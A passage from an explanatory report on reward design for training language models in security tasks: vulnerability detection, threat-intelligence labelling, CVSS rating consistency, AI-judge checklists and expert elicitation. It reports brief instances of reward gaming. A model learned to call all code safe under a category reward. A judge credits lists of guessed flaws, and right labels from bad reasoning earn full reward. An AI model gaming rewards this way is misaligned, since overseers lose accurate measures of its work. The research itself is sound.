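| Use after free in the scheduled change, with a vague explanation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same, explaining what happens if someone unplugs the keyboard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

A lucky guess still gets a much higher reward than a miss, but a lower one than a correct explanation. Training compares eight answers to each question, as in GRPO. It gives extra weight to questions the model usually gets wrong. It also gives extra weight to flawed code, because calling code safe is easier than finding a flaw.

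Li and colleagues also tried simpler rewards, for only the yes-or-no verdict or only the right category of flaw, and both left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. With the category reward, it learned to call everything safe. A yes-or-no reward also rewards many wrong explanations. DeepSeek-R1 correctly called flawed code vulnerable in 5,527 answers, but only about a third identified the actual flaw.

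### What the training gained

The main test checks whether a model finds the recorded flaw and also recognises that the fixed version no longer has it:

| Result for each pair | Original Qwen3-4B | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Right about both versions | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Missed the flaw and cleared the fixed code | 87.6% | 65.8% |
| Reported the flaw in both versions | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Wrong about both versions | 3.8% | 6.2% |

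After training, the model found the flaw 28% of the time, up from 9%, but it also wrongly reported the flaw in 12% of the fixed examples, up from 5%. Training it to imitate AI-written reasoning had already raised the share of pairs it got fully right to 15.0%, and reinforcement learning added another 7.6 points. The final score matched that of DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model from 2025.

The judge ignores any flaws an answer lists other than the one in the record, so a model could name several likely flaws and get credit if one of them matched. In practice, an analyst would have to investigate all the others, and the test scores don't count those false alarms.

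The judge seems accurate. The researchers checked its decisions on 400 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found one mistake, compared with 59 by GPT-4.1 mini, which often accepted answers that used the right keywords but misunderstood the cause. An independent judge, Qwen3.5-122B, gave the trained model almost the same score. But both judges relied on the public records, so their agreement can't reveal flaws that nobody has recorded.

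All the models did poorly on improper access control, where code often lacks a permission check. Recognising such a flaw requires information about who should have access, which the code may not contain. The system's owner or an analyst would have to supply it.

### Right labels for bad reasons

Threat intelligence analysts read reports about attacks and label them with standard identifiers, such as techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 32,000 labelling questions like these. A program compares each answer with the official label and gives full credit for a match. On some tasks, it gives partial credit for a closely related technique or a list that overlaps the official one.

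This reward needs no AI judge, but it often gives the model nothing to learn from. There are 944 identifiers for types of software weakness alone, so all eight of the model's answers to a question may score zero. GRPO then has no better answer to reinforce.

To get round this, the researchers showed the model the correct label whenever none of its eight answers was fully right, and asked it for a short explanation. A model that already knows the label can still justify it poorly, so they filtered out explanations that revealed the hint, had too little basis in the question or scored badly with a small quality classifier. They then trained the model on the remaining explanations, with the hint removed from the question.

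The table shows average scores on 12 tests:

| Model | Original | Checkable reward only | With filtered explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1 | 42.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.6 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the checkable reward, but filtering the explanations also seems to matter. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 57.8 when trained on unfiltered explanations, the same as when trained on the correct labels alone. Each figure comes from one training run. The scores may also be somewhat high, because Alam and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep partly based on questions that also appear in five of the tests.

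The filter applies only to explanations written with the label visible. When the model answers an ordinary question, the program compares only its answer with the label, so a right answer based on bad reasoning still earns the full reward.

Accurate labels also don't guarantee a useful explanation. GPT-5.2 compared the models' answers for clarity and use of evidence and security concepts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rated answers from two other training methods higher, although those methods averaged only 49.7 and 53.7 on the tests. Two people who graded 100 of the answers agreed with GPT-5.2 about as closely as with each other.

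### How consistently professionals rate severity

One task in *Minerva* is to predict severity ratings, with the US National Vulnerability Database as the answer key. The database uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an analyst rates eight features of a flaw and a formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. A program can check the arithmetic, but people often disagree about the ratings.

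Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users each rate four flaws. The researchers took the correct answers from the official guidance:

| Flaw | Question | Correct answer | Users who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious file in Google Chrome | Is the attack through the network or local? | Network | about 70% |
| Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | Is the attack through the network or local? | Local | about 60% |
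| Link that runs an attacker's code on a website | Does the victim have to do anything? | Yes | 76% |
| Web page that stores an attacker's code | Does the victim have to do anything? | Yes | 58% |
| Either of the two website flaws | Does the flaw affect anything beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | about 40% |

For the stored code, two randomly chosen users would agree only 51% of the time, and users differed on whether visiting the page counted as doing something. On the last question, about 60% of users answered no for all five flaws the researchers examined, whether or not that was correct. A majority vote would therefore give the wrong label for both website flaws.

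Many users also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 43% changed level. An older study cited by Wunder and colleagues found that 38% of participants' ratings differed in severity level from the database's.

Users with more years of CVSS work were no more accurate than those with fewer. Accuracy was higher among users who consulted the official documents while rating and among those who scored better on a short quiz about the rules. Organisers could use such a quiz as seed questions, but all the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

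### Missing information, unclear rules or risk tolerance

Much of the disagreement in the table seems to come from unclear rules. The researchers deliberately chose ratings that depend little on the surrounding system, but users still interpreted them differently. The guidance is also spread over three documents, which about 30% of users had never read.

Missing information matters more for ratings of the damage a flaw could do. Users commented 67 times that they lacked the context for these ratings, for example because they didn't know what data the system held, compared with only 20 times for the three ratings in the table. Fuller descriptions of the affected system would probably help most with ratings of damage.

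CVSS scores aren't supposed to reflect risk tolerance, and the survey didn't measure it. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, warns against using it to measure risk, but 56% of users included CVSS in their risk assessments. Some also let their own sense of urgency affect the ratings. One deliberately picked an unsuitable rating to get the low score that seemed right.

A reward based on the database therefore trains a model to follow the interpretation of the rules used in the database. That isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should shut down a scanner to install a fix today or wait until the weekend, because that decision also depends on the hospital's tolerance for risk.

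Missing information and risk tolerance could also divide analysts in alert triage, where they decide which warnings from monitoring software to investigate. An organisation could give analysts the same alerts twice, adding details about the affected system the second time. A control group would see the original alerts twice, to measure how much analysts change their minds without new information. If agreement rose more among analysts who received the extra details than in the control group, missing information had caused some of the disagreement. Any remaining disagreement could still come from unclear rules, mistakes or different tolerance for risk.

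### Revising a checklist with 36 labels

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how a few pass-or-fail labels could improve an AI judge's checklist. They invented 12 cloud computing systems with known weaknesses, along with reports describing those weaknesses. Some reports were correct and others contained a planted error, such as a missed weakness or an exaggerated danger.

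Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist for each system, and a report had to meet every item to pass. The AI judge passed only 5.6% of correct reports, because the checklists included requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. Under this rule, even if each of ten items independently failed just 5% of correct reports, only about 60% of correct reports would pass.

The researchers then showed 36 reports from four of the systems to Opus, with each report labeled pass or fail. They told Opus that security analysts had supplied the labels, but no analyst had. The researchers knew which reports were correct because they had built the errors into the experiment.

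In one revision, Opus stopped requiring advice and added a general question about whether the report covered every other real weakness. The revised judge passed 81–83% of correct reports and still caught nearly all the flawed ones. It passed 75% of correct reports on the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels.

Further revision without labels undid some of this progress. When Opus was asked to look for gaps and ambiguity, it deleted the general question from nearly every checklist, describing it as vague in one note. Before this revision, the judge caught every report that omitted a weakness the original checklist hadn't anticipated. After four rounds, it caught 25% of them in one run and 8% in another.

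Asgari and colleagues measured how much each checklist item matters by dividing the credit for each rejected report equally among the items it failed. If a flawed report fails only one item, that item gets all the credit, and deleting it would let the report pass. AI models deleted 186 items while revising the checklists. Of these, 78 had been the only item to catch at least one flawed report, and only two had helped reject a correct one. The researchers recommend protecting items learned from labels and testing every other change against labelled reports.

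The method could require little of analysts' time, since 36 labels would take three hours at five minutes a report. But the built-in labels all followed one clear standard, whereas real analysts might disagree about which weaknesses a report must mention. The researchers also used the checklists only for grading, so we don't know how well the checklists would work as a reward.

### Asking security experts for probabilities

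Structured expert judgment could help with questions that have no public record, such as how likely an attack on a company is to succeed. Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues tried it in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) because they considered the scientific data on security risks inadequate. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Roger Cooke, one of those colleagues, lists information security among the applications of the classical model.

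Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment wrote the questions and tested them on a small group of security experts. Structured interviews then covered seed questions and questions about the risks. Ryan and colleagues used the answers to build starting probability distributions for models of cyber attacks. This shows that organisers can turn security experts' judgments into usable estimates, though not that the estimates were accurate.

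Expert estimates are useful here because data is scarce, but that scarcity also makes seed questions harder to write. Organisers could instead ask about future events, such as how many of a set of newly published flaws attackers will exploit within six months. As with the surgeons, the resulting weights should apply only to the risk estimates.

None of these projects tests a reward made from security analysts' own judgments. *VULPO* and *Minerva* rely on public records, and the 2012 study trained no language model. The security merge described earlier combined models that answer questions, not reward models. A direct test could train one model on public records and another on analysts' marks for the same code. Independent analysts would then check both models' answers on code with newly planted flaws, counting the flaws each model found and its false alarms.
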